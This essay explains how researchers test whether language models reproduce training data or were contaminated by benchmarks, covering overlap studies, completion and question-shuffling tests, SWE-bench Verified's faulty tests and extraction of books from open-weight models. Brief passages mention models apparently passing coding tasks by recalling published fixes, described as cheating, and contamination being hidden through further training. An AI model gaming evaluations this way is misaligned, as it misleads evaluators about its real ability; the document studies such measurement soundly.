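Models' answers need to be measured separately because models may use common wording more often than people do. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 ordinary requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Rwanda or a tutorial on setting up a web server. None of the requests was designed to make a model recite its training data.

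The researchers searched ten terabytes of web text, collected up to March 2022, for passages of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the models' answers. They excluded wording that the prompt had supplied. On average, the share of a model's text that matched ranged from 7% for Gemini to 15% for Claude 3 Opus. The models' training data were secret and probably included newer pages, so the overlap with those data may be higher.

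People's writing overlapped less than the models' did. For comparison, the team used short stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training data ended. The median human text had no 50-character match in any of the three groups, while the median overlap for some models was as high as 7.5%. Nearly every text, human or model, contained a 30-character match, so a match of that length is almost worthless as evidence.

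The film reviews were an exception. Their average overlap was above 7% even though the median was zero, because a few reviewers had copied whole reviews. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 repeated older reviews from the same site and 21 repeated text from other sites. Anyone using human texts as a negative control has to check for plagiarism, because it would make innocent overlap look more common than it is.

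Overlap depended as much on the kind of text as on who wrote it. Explanatory texts overlapped three to ten times as much as creative ones, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27% overlap. An auditor who suspects that an AI copied an encyclopedia entry should therefore compare its answer with other encyclopedia entries by the same AI.

Some of the overlapping text consisted of stock phrases that many people could write independently, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Other matches were distinctive, such as GPT-4o's "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which occurs on only a handful of web pages. The 7% to 15% overlap therefore includes both coincidence and memorization, and treating all of it as a false-positive rate would overstate how often models match text by coincidence.

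Aerni and colleagues asked the models for news articles about real events, some from before their training data ended and some from after. Overlap with existing text was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which the models could have read about. This suggests that roughly half of the overlap in articles about those events would have occurred even if the models had memorized no coverage of them. The estimate is rough because there were only 20 prompts of each kind, the two sets covered different events, and a model can also reproduce old articles when writing about new events.

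Long matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of the answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Most of the longest matches included code, which programmers often write the same way. But some were so long, with the same variable names and comments, that they are unlikely to be coincidences.

All these rates count matches with any page in a huge collection, and the chance of matching one private document is far smaller, as the mismatched papers show. An auditor should therefore use a control that contains about as much text as the case itself. A high match rate against ten terabytes of text is not a reason to dismiss a 100-character match with a single secret memo, and a low rate against one memo doesn't show that a match somewhere on the web is suspicious.

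### How alike different models' answers are

Two models can also give the same answer without reproducing any one page. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. A single model's repeated answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

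Sometimes the wording was identical. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, qwen-max and qwen-plus both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The two models belong to the same family and may share much of their training. An auditor who didn't know that could easily mistake the nine-word match for copying.

In the stricter comparison by Schaeffer and colleagues, answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. A score of 0.75 may therefore reflect little more than two models answering the same question. The scores measure similarity of meaning, so they can be high even when two answers share few words.

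Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and recorded what each answer compared time to, which was sometimes several things. Suppose a forbidden document compares time to a river and an AI then does the same. Even if a model that had read the document was certain to repeat the comparison, the likelihood ratio could be no higher than 1 divided by the share of answers that make the comparison without the model having read the document.

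| Time compared to | Share of the 750 answers | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| a river | 80.5% | 1.2 |
| a sculptor | 18.4% | 5.4 |
| a pickpocket | 16.4% | 6.1 |
| a weaver | 13.6% | 7.4 |
| a candle | 2.3% | 44 |

A match on the river is almost no evidence of copying, but a match on the candle could be useful. About one answer in six used the pickpocket, which would strike most readers as original, so intuition is a poor guide to which answers are unusual for models. The shares also combine 15 models, and the model under suspicion may have a different most common answer, so an auditor should measure the shares for that model. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so chance matches would usually be less common on other topics.

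Neither study shows that models are more alike than people. The river is a very old human metaphor for time, and people asked for a metaphor might choose it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from paid online workers, but excluded the answers because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Other work does suggest that essays written with heavy use of AI resemble each other more than essays written without it. In a randomized trial, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays that people wrote with and without AI. On a two-dimensional map of the essays' meanings, those written without AI spread widely, while those written with heavy use of AI formed a small, separate cluster. Essays by people who only asked the AI for advice, or used it like a search engine, were closer to those written without AI. Such maps distort distances,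 so an auditor can't take a similarity figure from this one.

### Why two samples are not two independent writers

Coulthard's argument depends on a writer having many free choices in a sentence, and models seem to have fewer. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares how often phrases repeat in human and model text, and concludes that people follow the same three words with a greater variety of fourth words than models do. A ten-word match is therefore weaker evidence of copying, on average, in a model's text than in a person's.

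If a model keeps no memory between sessions, its first answer doesn't affect its second. But both come from the same probabilities, so if 80% of its answers call time a river, two separate answers will both do so 64% of the time.

Models with overlapping training data are not fully independent, but they still differ. Jiang and colleagues collected 1,250 answers to each request from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that those 50 would come from about 22 models if similarity didn't depend on which model wrote an answer, and from only one if the models' answers never mixed. A second model can therefore only partly substitute for the first. If it doesn't produce a suspicious phrase, the first model may simply use that phrase more often. The same difficulty arises when investigators compare two models'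 reasoning to find out whether one trained on the other's.

People also repeat themselves. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared separate sets of reviews by the same human author and found 58 exact sentence matches, even though the reviews were about different things. When GPT 5.2 imitated the author, its reviews had only two or three exact matches with the author's text. A rule that treated three identical sentences as proof of copying would flag the author's own new reviews more readily than the imitations. The sensible control for such an imitation is another text by the same author, which would show that two or three shared sentences are not many.

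The rate of matching also depends on the wording of the request. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unusual metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. When Aerni and colleagues told models not to reproduce existing text, the average overlap for Llama 3.1 models fell from about 16% to about 6%. Some answers still contained matches of 600 to 700 characters. A control run with a different prompt, or without the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot, may therefore give the wrong rate even if the model is the same.

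The best control keeps the model, its instructions and the request the same and removes only the forbidden text. This is easy if the text was a file the AI could open during a task, but much harder if it was in the training data, because few auditors can train a second model without it.

### How a 1% error rate became 28.5%

A threshold that works on one collection of texts can fail on another. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, when they estimated how much of the web contains AI-generated text. Their main detector was an open version of Pangram, a program trained to recognise machine writing. Such detectors test whether a machine wrote a text, not whether it was derived from another text, but the paper's results show how much an error rate can vary between collections.

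The researchers chose a threshold that flagged 1% of the human-written English texts in a benchmark. They then ran the detector on web pages from before 2022, when AI-generated text was rare online, and counted every flag as a false positive. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that contained English and at least one other language.

In tests on fully AI-generated English text, the detector caught about 72.5%. If it caught the same share in every setting, a flag would have these likelihood ratios:

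| Human-written texts | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| English benchmark | 1% | 73 |
| English-only web pages | 4.5% | 16 |
| Bilingual web pages | 28.5% | 2.5 |

Someone who relied on the benchmark would overstate the evidence against a bilingual page almost thirtyfold.

The flags might have been correct if those early pages contained more machine-written text than the researchers assumed. To check, the researchers ran 20,100 of the pages through Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the developer of the open detector. The open detector had flagged 1,593 of these pages, while Pangram 4 flagged none of those and two others. So it is very unlikely that many of the original flags were correct, although two detectors from one developer could miss some of the same texts.

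Visokay and colleagues also tested whether two of their detectors made independent mistakes, the assumption that failed for Juola's authorship tests. On 1.77 million early pages with English text, the open version of Pangram and Binoculars, which works differently, flagged 5,278 of the same pages. This is very close to the roughly 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. However, the two detectors tended to miss the same AI-written texts. An auditor could therefore multiply their false-positive rates on these pages, but not their miss rates.

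The false positives clustered by website, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates rather than to what people had written. Templates can also distort a test of copying, since two pages may share a long menu or legal notice that neither author wrote. They also reduce the effective size of a control sample, because a thousand pages from one website may all contain the same template. A test that passes on all of them could still fail on another site.

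## Testing for benchmark contamination with items the model cannot have seen

Few auditors can train a second copy of a model without the suspected text, but they can instead use the new questions that people keep writing in the style of old benchmarks. A model can't have trained on a question written after its training ended, so if a contamination test flags one, the flag is a false positive.

Auditors look for contamination by matching text. If they have the training data, they can search it for n-grams from the benchmark. If they have only the model, they can give it the first part of a benchmark question and see whether it writes the rest.

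### Searching the training data

Searching the training data shows directly whether a question is in it, but a match can mislead. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, give the example of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. Any model trained on Wikipedia has probably seen the passages, so an n-gram search will find them even if the questions and answers are absent.

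Stock phrases cause false matches too. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems. The instruction "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurred 6,519 times, so a search for seven-word runs would flag every problem that ends with it. Anand avoided most such endings by taking a run of words from the middle of each problem. Of the 346 problems long enough to supply 15 words, 183 (53%) had a match. Of the 219 long enough to supply 25 words, 77 (35%) had a match. Anand considers a 25-word match very unlikely to occur by chance.

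Even a real match doesn't show that the model scores higher because of it. Anthropic looked into this in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how it tested the model. One of the benchmarks was CharXiv Reasoning, which asks about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic searched its training data for items with distinctive answers and confirmed that most of the question-and-answer pairs were there. It then altered 100 items so that the correct answer changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest.

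Claude Mythos Preview and two rival models scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Models that relied on recalled answers should have scored lower. However, the altered items may have been easier, which could hide some benefit from memorization. Anthropic left out the results for another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it found many of the images in its training data but could write equivalent variants for only a few questions.

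Outsiders can seldom run these searches, because most developers keep their training data secret.

### Completing half a question

The completion test requires access only to the model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Reasoning or Memorization?* to investigate why reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, had improved the maths scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random. Meta's Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training. Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had already been trained on the benchmarks and that reinforcement learning merely brought out memorised answers.

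In one test, each model received the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem and continued it with the most likely next token at every step, and the result was compared with the actual ending. One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question with "it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power?" and went on to solve it. Llama 3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors. Nothing in the prompt points to $2^{24}$, so Qwen's match is hard to explain without training on the problem. The match would be weaker evidence if the prompt had run as far as "is a perfect", because many models could guess "$n$th power".

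The table shows how often each model completed a problem exactly. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year in this collection, and LiveMathBench is a set of 100 problems. The versions of AIME and LiveMathBench in the table are newer than the two models.

| Model and problems | First 40% given | First 60% given | First 80% given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 39.2% | 54.6% | 65.8% |
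| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 0.6% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |

Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273 of the 500 older problems and none of the 130 newer ones, which is strong evidence of contamination. But given 80%, both models exactly completed a few problems they should never have seen.

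Wu and colleagues also counted how often a model reached the right answer when given only the first 60% of a problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 53.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This adds little independent evidence, because a model that recalls the rest of a question can then solve it without having memorized the answer.

To test their explanation of the random rewards, the researchers generated new, random arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on them only when the rewards were correct. This fits the explanation, but the problems differ from competition maths in many ways besides being new.

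### How often the completion test is wrong

In a November 2026 paper, Anand audited the completion test itself on seven models: two from the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, two from Qwen3, two from DeepSeek's R1-Distill, and Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. The 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026 served as negative controls.

The audit used two scores. Exact match requires the continuation to reproduce the whole remainder, apart from differences such as formatting. ROUGE-L is more lenient and finds the longest sequence of words that occur in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. When the texts are the same length, the score is the length of that sequence divided by the length of one text. Anand cut each continuation to the length of the true remainder and flagged scores of at least 0.75. To be flagged, a continuation must therefore match six words of an eight-word remainder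 in the right order, or 19 words of a 25-word remainder.

Exact match flagged none of the controls with the first 40% or 60% of a problem, but it flagged 8.6% with the first 80%, or 36 of the 420 combinations of model and problem. ROUGE-L flagged 2.1% with the first 60% and 13.1% with the first 80%.

Some of those flags might be correct. Three of the models could have trained on AIME 2025, and versions of several of its problems were online before the competition. But AIME 2026 took place after all seven models were finished, and exact match with an 80% prefix still flagged 6.2% of the combinations. Every model had at least one false positive. AIME problems often end with a request such as "Find m+n", which may be all the model has left to complete.

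Without these controls, an auditor could easily accuse the wrong model. Given 80% of each problem, Olmo 3 exactly completed 11.0% of MATH-500 (55 problems) and 11.7% of the AIME controls, so its MATH-500 matches don't by themselves show memorization. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 25.4% of MATH-500 and 13.3% of the controls, so about half of its matches might have occurred without contamination.

### Why short remainders get flagged

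The audit's main finding is that the number of words left to complete has a large effect. The table shows ROUGE-L flags on MATH-500 when each model received 60% of the problem.

| Words left | Number of problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| 9 to 14 | 162 | 22.8% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| 15 to 24 | 105 | 16.2% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
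| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |

Remainders of eight words or fewer accounted for 49% to 73% of each model's flags. The share of MATH-500 items with remainders this short rises from 36% at a 60% prefix to 73% at an 80% prefix, so a longer prefix makes the problem worse.

A model that memorized a problem has more chances to make a mistake when the remainder is long, so correct flags should become rarer along with false positives. The fall from 31.5% to 5.5% therefore isn't purely a fall in false positives. The row for 15 to 24 words is more useful for separating correct flags from false positives, because guessing should be difficult at that length. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still had more than four times the rate of Olmo 3 in that row.

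Anand recommends prefixes of at most 60%, remainders of at least 15 words, and exact match instead of ROUGE-L. Wu and colleagues' main result would still hold under these rules, since it used exact match and a 60% prefix, but the rules would exclude many of its shorter problems.

The zero false positives at 60% are weaker evidence than the audit's 95% interval of 0% to 0.9% suggests, because that interval treats all 420 results as independent. The seven models all completed the same 60 problems, and an ending that one model can guess is probably easy for the others. For a single model, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag none of 60 problems about one time in twenty. The controls also have to match the benchmark in length. If AIME problems are longer than those in MATH-500, they leave more words to complete, so they would understate the test's false-positive rate on MATH-500. Even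 a 5% rate, though, would account for only about 25 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 273 exact completions.

### Using other models as a control

Anand pre-registered four predictions before running the main experiment, and three held. Every model had more flags on short remainders, exact match at a 60% prefix flagged at most one of the 30 AIME 2026 problems for any model, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had more flags than Olmo 3 after a correction for shared phrasing.

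The failed prediction was that shared phrasing would explain at least 30% of the 384 flags. It explained only 21%. Anand compared each continuation with the real ending of its problem and with the endings of other MATH-500 problems of similar length. If a continuation matched its own ending no better than it matched the closest 1% of the others, the match could just reflect phrasing common across the benchmark. Most short endings were instead predictable from the start of the particular problem, so filtering out stock phrases would leave most of the false positives.

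Other models' scores can serve as a comparison because those models are given the same problem with the same clues. Anand counted a flag as specific to one model only if models from other families had a median ROUGE-L score below 0.5 on that problem.

| Flags on MATH-500 | First 40% given | First 60% given | First 80% given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all | 13.0% | 22.6% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, specific | 9.8% | 11.4% | 12.0% |
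| Olmo 3, all | 2.4% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
| Olmo 3, specific | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The specific flags hardly change with the length of the prefix, as should be the case for a measure that no longer depends on how guessable the ending is. But the absence of a specific flag doesn't show that a model hasn't memorized a problem. If every family had memorized it, its ending would look predictable and the comparison would remove the flag. This is a real risk here because four of the five control models for Qwen2.5 are Qwen models or were built from them. The 11.4% therefore probably underestimates what Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can recall.

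### Contamination that leaves no verbatim trace

A model can learn from a benchmark and still fail the completion test. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on text from a stronger model. Wu and colleagues found that the original model, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. In Anand's test, the distilled model completed 2.6%. Further training probably did not remove everything the original had learned from those problems, so the distilled model may still benefit from them even though it rarely reproduces their wording. Anand calls this result consistent with a false negative but not proof of one, since nobody measured how much of the benefit survived.

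Ordinary training to follow instructions may have a similar effect. At a 60% prefix, Wu and colleagues measured 21.2% exact completion for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, and Anand measured 8.8% for the version trained to follow instructions. The two studies may have scored matches slightly differently, but that probably doesn't explain the gap.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately contaminated models and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Every detection method they tried became less accurate on every benchmark, and they argue that the models had not forgotten the material. A developer could hide contamination this way on purpose, or by accident, since reinforcement learning is now a normal part of training.

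Paraphrases can also hide contamination. If a web page rewords a problem and gives its solution, a model can learn the answer without seeing the original wording. We would not then expect the model to complete the original word for word, and an n-gram search of the training data would miss the page too.

Measuring how often the test misses contamination requires a model whose training data is known. Anand came close with Olmo 3, whose developers removed benchmark problems from the later stages of its training but not from the first. Anand roughly estimated which problems remained by using a large collection of web text, where 28 of them had a 15-word match. ROUGE-L flagged one of those 28 and 16 of the 163 problems with no match in either that collection or OLMo 2's data. Problems with a match were not flagged more often, but 28 problems are too few to show much, and neither collection is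 Olmo 3's actual training data.

### Shuffling the questions

Oren and colleagues designed a test that avoids the problem of guessable endings. Many benchmarks list their questions in no meaningful order, so a model should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other unless it has seen the list. A model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which.

The auditor asks the model for the probability of the whole list in its published order, shuffles the questions, and asks again. If $k$ of $m$ shuffled lists are more probable than the original, the p-value is

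$$\hat p=\frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the original order, the p-value is 0.01. For an uncontaminated model, the published order is equally likely to have any rank, so a result this low occurs one time in a hundred. An auditor who flags p-values of 0.01 or less therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 1% and needs no newer questions as a control. A predictable ending doesn't affect the result, because every shuffled list contains it too.

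This version needs many shuffles to produce a very small p-value. Oren and colleagues' main version divides the list into groups of consecutive questions, shuffles within each group, and uses a standard statistical test to check whether the original orders are more probable than average. The main version needs less computation, but its guarantee is only approximate and improves as the sample grows.

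The test was tried on a model trained for the purpose, with ten sets of benchmark questions planted in its data. It detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and missed all three that appeared once. In a follow-up, the test became reliable at around four copies of a set. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model never saw the benchmark, but good evidence that the benchmark file didn't appear many times in its training data.

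Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on seven benchmarks, not counting MMLU, a large collection of exams. Only one of the 28 p-values was below 0.05. It was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. With 28 tests, one or two would fall below 0.05 by chance even if none of the models had been trained on the benchmarks. A p-value of 0.001 is harder to dismiss, but they consider it borderline after allowing for the number of tests.

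The guarantee fails if the order of the questions is meaningful, for example because the file numbers them or groups similar ones together. Oren and colleagues checked for this with BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, and GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The test flagged at least one of these models on 14 of MMLU's 57 files, although neither could have seen them. Without these negative controls, the test would have led to false accusations. Oren and colleagues ask people who publish benchmarks to shuffle the questions first, which would make the guarantee hold.

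The completion test and the order test also measure different things. The order test can show that a model was trained on a benchmark file, but it can't identify which questions the model memorized, and it will miss questions scattered across separate web pages. It also requires the model's probabilities for a given text, which many companies don't provide.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

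Programming benchmarks are especially exposed to contamination because their tasks often come from public software projects. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a real bug and the code before the fix, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI stopped reporting results in February 2026. OpenAI had found that many of the tests were faulty, in addition to the signs of contamination described earlier.

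OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task never mentions a function called `get_annotation`, but its tests try to load a function with that name and fail if it isn't there. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

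These flaws make contamination matter more, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the required name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, a task from Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model could have learned this from the public release notes, so its recall doesn't show that it had seen the benchmark or the code of the fix, but it still gave the model an advantage unrelated to programming skill.

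The roughly 82 flawed tasks also put a rough ceiling on honest scores, since a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. In April, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so it passed at least 50 of the flawed tasks. The model may have remembered the fixes or been good at guessing what a project's programmers would call a function, or the flaws may have been less serious than OpenAI thought.

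OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's check found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. This comparison is a partial control on the method, because GPT-5 questioned the models in the same way for both benchmarks. But in an audit soon afterward, the company estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

Other organisations were slower to act. Anthropic still included SWE-bench Verified in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

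### Comparing a model's code with the official fix

If a model's code resembles the official fix, the model may have memorized it, or there may be only one sensible way to fix the bug. Anthropic tried to separate these explanations for Claude Mythos Preview by having a version of Claude compare every attempted solution with the official one and estimate the probability of memorization. Anthropic instructed this version to ignore overlap that any competent programmer would produce. Evidence of memorization included identical code when other approaches were possible and matching comments with distinctive wording.

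A second, rule-based check looked only for substantial word-for-word overlap in comments. Such overlap is good evidence because comments don't affect how the program runs, so a programmer can phrase them in many ways. The check would have to leave out comments that were already in the code the model was given, as in the Astropy example.

Anthropic marked a task as suspect if either check flagged any attempt at it by any of the models compared. It then recalculated the scores without the suspect tasks, at every possible threshold for the first check. At a threshold of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks, and Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain the improvement.

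Trying every threshold is sensible because the conclusion then doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice, but it can't correct for memorization the checks miss. A model that has memorized a bug fix and writes it in different words would pass both checks. In one case Anthropic describes, the model developed and tested its own solution, then reproduced the official solution's exact helper functions at the end, seemingly from memory. If it had stopped earlier, its code might not have looked suspicious.

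Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for these checks, although it could have measured one by running them on solutions to the private programming tasks it also uses for testing, which are in no training data. Any solution flagged there would be a false positive, so the rate would show how well the instruction to ignore unavoidable overlap works. The same problem affects a result from the security company Endor Labs, which reported that Claude Fable 5 cheated on 38 of 200 coding tasks, almost always by remembering published fixes. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a model that had never seen the fixes would write similar code.

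For BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, Anthropic withheld the tools instead of comparing texts. Without web search or extended reasoning, Claude Mythos Preview still answered 24.0% correctly. Some of its long answers showed real deduction, so Anthropic also looked only at the short ones, of which 15.1% were correct. It considers this the better upper limit on memorization. (An agent that does have web search can look up leaked answers, which is a separate problem.)

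By September 2026, Anthropic had dropped SWE-bench Verified from the results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The card's section on the remaining SWE-bench benchmarks describes no check for memorized fixes. The card adds DeepSWE, a benchmark with 113 tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination. However, Anthropic found that some of DeepSWE's hidden tests, which were often written for a single reference solution, rejected other equally valid solutions.

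New questions can also end up in the training data of later models. The same card includes a score of 91.33% without tools on maths problems drawn from research papers posted in June 2026. The model's training data also runs to June 2026, and Anthropic had not checked whether it included any of the papers.

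## Extraction studies of whether a model was trained on a text

A benchmark problem may leave only a few words for a model to complete, and the model can often guess them. Books and articles provide much longer passages. In the standard extraction test, researchers take 100 tokens from a document, give a model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

Inferring from a successful extraction that a model was trained on a passage takes two steps. First, if the passage is too unpredictable for the model to have composed it, the wording must be stored in the weights. Second, the wording can only have got there through training, so the training data must have contained the passage or something very close to it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often leave the first step untested, and that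 every extraction study should measure how easily the model produces similar text that it can't have memorized.

Failure to extract a text from a model is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Lemley and Cooper cite estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data, so a model will fail to reproduce most of the passages it was trained on.

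### Why researchers ask for 50 tokens

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as the field's minimum for claiming extraction. Length matters because the probabilities of the separate tokens multiply. Few passages of ordinary prose are predictable enough for a model to give each correct token a 90% chance, and even then it would produce a particular 50-token passage only about 0.5% of the time and a 100-token passage about 0.003% of the time.

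Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured the effect of completion length using OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. They used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the data ended. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the model had to produce the next 10 or 50 tokens.

| Tokens to complete | Training passages completed | False-positive rate, from later passages | Likelihood ratio |
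|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.54% | 1.84% | 4.1 |
| 50 | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 19 |

At 10 tokens, predictability alone could explain about a quarter of the apparent extractions. At 50 tokens, the model completed only one of the later passages, and the researchers found that it had been in the training data, so the real likelihood ratio may be much higher than 19. But even zero false positives in 5,000 controls would only rule out a false-positive rate above about 0.06%, so the experiment can't establish that the ratio is much above 12. The 50-token test also missed more than 99% of the training passages.

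A test that records only success or failure discards information. Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability that it would produce a whole passage, without generating any text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use this probability as a score and compute a p-value from each passage's rank among the controls, using the same formula as Oren and colleagues' test with shuffled questions.

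With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token completion needed a probability above 95% to count as memorized, while a 50-token completion needed only about 0.0009%. About 2.7% of the training passages passed the 50-token test, and 1.2% passed the 10-token test. The likelihood ratio for passing the 50-token test is about 27, so a pass would raise a 1% prior probability that a passage was in the training data to about 22%.

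Even a long match is almost no evidence of training if the prompt supplied the words. When asked to repeat a passage, a version of OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions copied 70.1% of 3,000 training passages and 70.6% of 3,000 later ones, so such a match has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found a subtler case. They used a method that searches for a strange prompt, shorter than the target sentence, that makes a model produce the sentence. After they loosened the method's definition of success, it worked on Llama 2 13B both for a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. The prompt it found for Brunson's remark contained several words from the remark.

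### Books in open-weight models

Researchers can calculate these probabilities for any open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did so for 14 models and 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. All 200 came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several of the models were trained on. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular books and works by authors who were suing Meta.

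They took the first 100 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50, would generate exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted passage.

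Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, with about 96% coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49% of *The Alchemist*. The next table uses a stricter minimum probability of 1%. All three models had trained on Books3, which contains both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
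| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

An auditor who didn't know Pythia's training data might wrongly take the 0.40% figure as a sign that the model hadn't been trained on *Harry Potter*. The average for a whole collection can also mislead. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but almost all of a few books.

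Coverage also depends on how much of the book the researchers put in the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But the same model wrote out almost all of *Harry Potter* when the researchers supplied only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and chapter headings. Their program repeatedly searched for a highly probable continuation and added a heading whenever the text would otherwise have ended. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the book, where 1 is a perfect match.

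### Two kinds of negative control

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues checked for false positives by changing only the model in one comparison and only the books in another.

The first check used Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The test text was *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates that Llama 3.1 70B had largely memorized. Phi 4 passed the threshold in only four small areas, all of them widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had memorized these quotations from a common source, but an auditor could easily mistake them for evidence that it had trained on Coates's book.

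In his later note, Cooper calls changing the model the weaker kind of control. If Phi 4 generally memorizes less than Llama, extraction might have failed on the rest of the book even if Phi 4 had been trained on it.

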